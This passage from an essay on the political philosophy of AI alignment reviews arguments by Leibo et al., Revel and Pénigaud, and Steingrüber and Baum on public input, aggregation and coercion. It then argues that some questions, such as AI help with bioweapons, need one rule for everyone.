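In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) question whether agreement is needed. They criticise the assumption that a society has a hidden common objective and that disagreement about it is a kind of misunderstanding. They associate this assumption with both Yudkowsky and the Habermas Machine. In their view, people with different aims can live together because they have ways of resolving conflicts, and trying to align a system with everyone may mean imposing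 one group's values on the others. This is a persuasive description of most societies, but elections and courts are among their ways of resolving conflicts, and these often produce one answer that binds the losers.

Revel and Pénigaud accept collective decisions but deny that an AI system can discover a collective will that those decisions should carry out. Different aggregation rules give different results, people express different preferences in a secret ballot than in public, and there is no agreement on what the general will is. Any summary of what people want is therefore only one of several reasonable ones. They think it should guide and inform public debate, while accountable institutions make the binding decisions. They warn that a government could silence opponents by claiming to know what the people, including those opponents, really want.

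Like Riker's, their argument is strongest against a complete set of priorities for society and weaker against the result of a single yes/no question.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask what public input is supposed to justify. If it is supposed to find the right values, its defenders face the usual doubts about voters' accuracy and independence. They also have to assume that there are right answers, although they turned to the public partly because they were unsure of this. If experts were better than the public at finding the answers, a jury theorem would support a vote among experts.

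The other possible justification is that public input prevents illegitimate coercion. Steingrüber and Baum list four claims that its defenders have to establish:

- Developers can coerce users through the rules they build into an AI system.
- Such coercion would be unjustified without public input.
- A democratic procedure would justify it.
- Rules chosen by experts could not avoid the problem in some other way.

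The third claim is difficult because somebody must choose the procedure before it can justify anything. If everyone affected must agree, the result may also be only a "lowest common normative denominator", too thin to guide a system. Adding detail brings back the coercion of those who disagree. For example, the consultation behind Collective Constitutional AI left out the statements on individual liberty and the common good that divided the two groups.

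The first claim depends on what alternatives people have. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat. Users who can easily switch to another assistant, or go to the shop themselves, are no more coerced than customers of a vegan supermarket. They would be coerced if everyone had to shop through that assistant. Steingrüber and Baum point out that keeping several differently aligned systems available could prevent such coercion, whether experts or the public choose the rules. They suggest that, at least for some uses, the best approach may combine expert judgement, public input and safeguards against monopoly.

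### Questions that need one answer

Using several systems works only when different answers can coexist. One sentence can hardly be both formal and casual, but one user can get formal answers while another gets casual ones. Combining their preferences into one objective creates a conflict that was not there before. On such questions, the critics of a single objective have the better case.

Being contraries is not enough, though, because one person's answer must also leave other people free to have theirs. The town's limits of 30, 40 and 50 km/h were contraries too, but everyone on the road needs the same limit. Letting each car owner choose which lives the car should protect would satisfy the owners and ignore the pedestrians. Where one person's answer would restrict other people's, someone must choose, and protections such as a worst-off rule, proportional turns or compensation have to work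 within a shared decision.

Some questions with contradictory answers also need one answer for everyone. An example is whether any widely available AI system will help a stranger make a biological weapon. A developer cannot satisfy people who want to forbid this by offering them a model that refuses, because the danger comes from the models other people use. The harm to others justifies a single rule for everyone, as Mill's principle would allow, and no vote has to reveal a general will.

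Users can decide other yes/no questions for themselves, such as whether their assistant may swear. But whether to let users decide a question is itself a yes/no question that needs one answer for everyone. A majority that wants to control how other people use their assistants can win that vote too, so a right to choose one's own system protects a minority only if the majority cannot easily repeal it.
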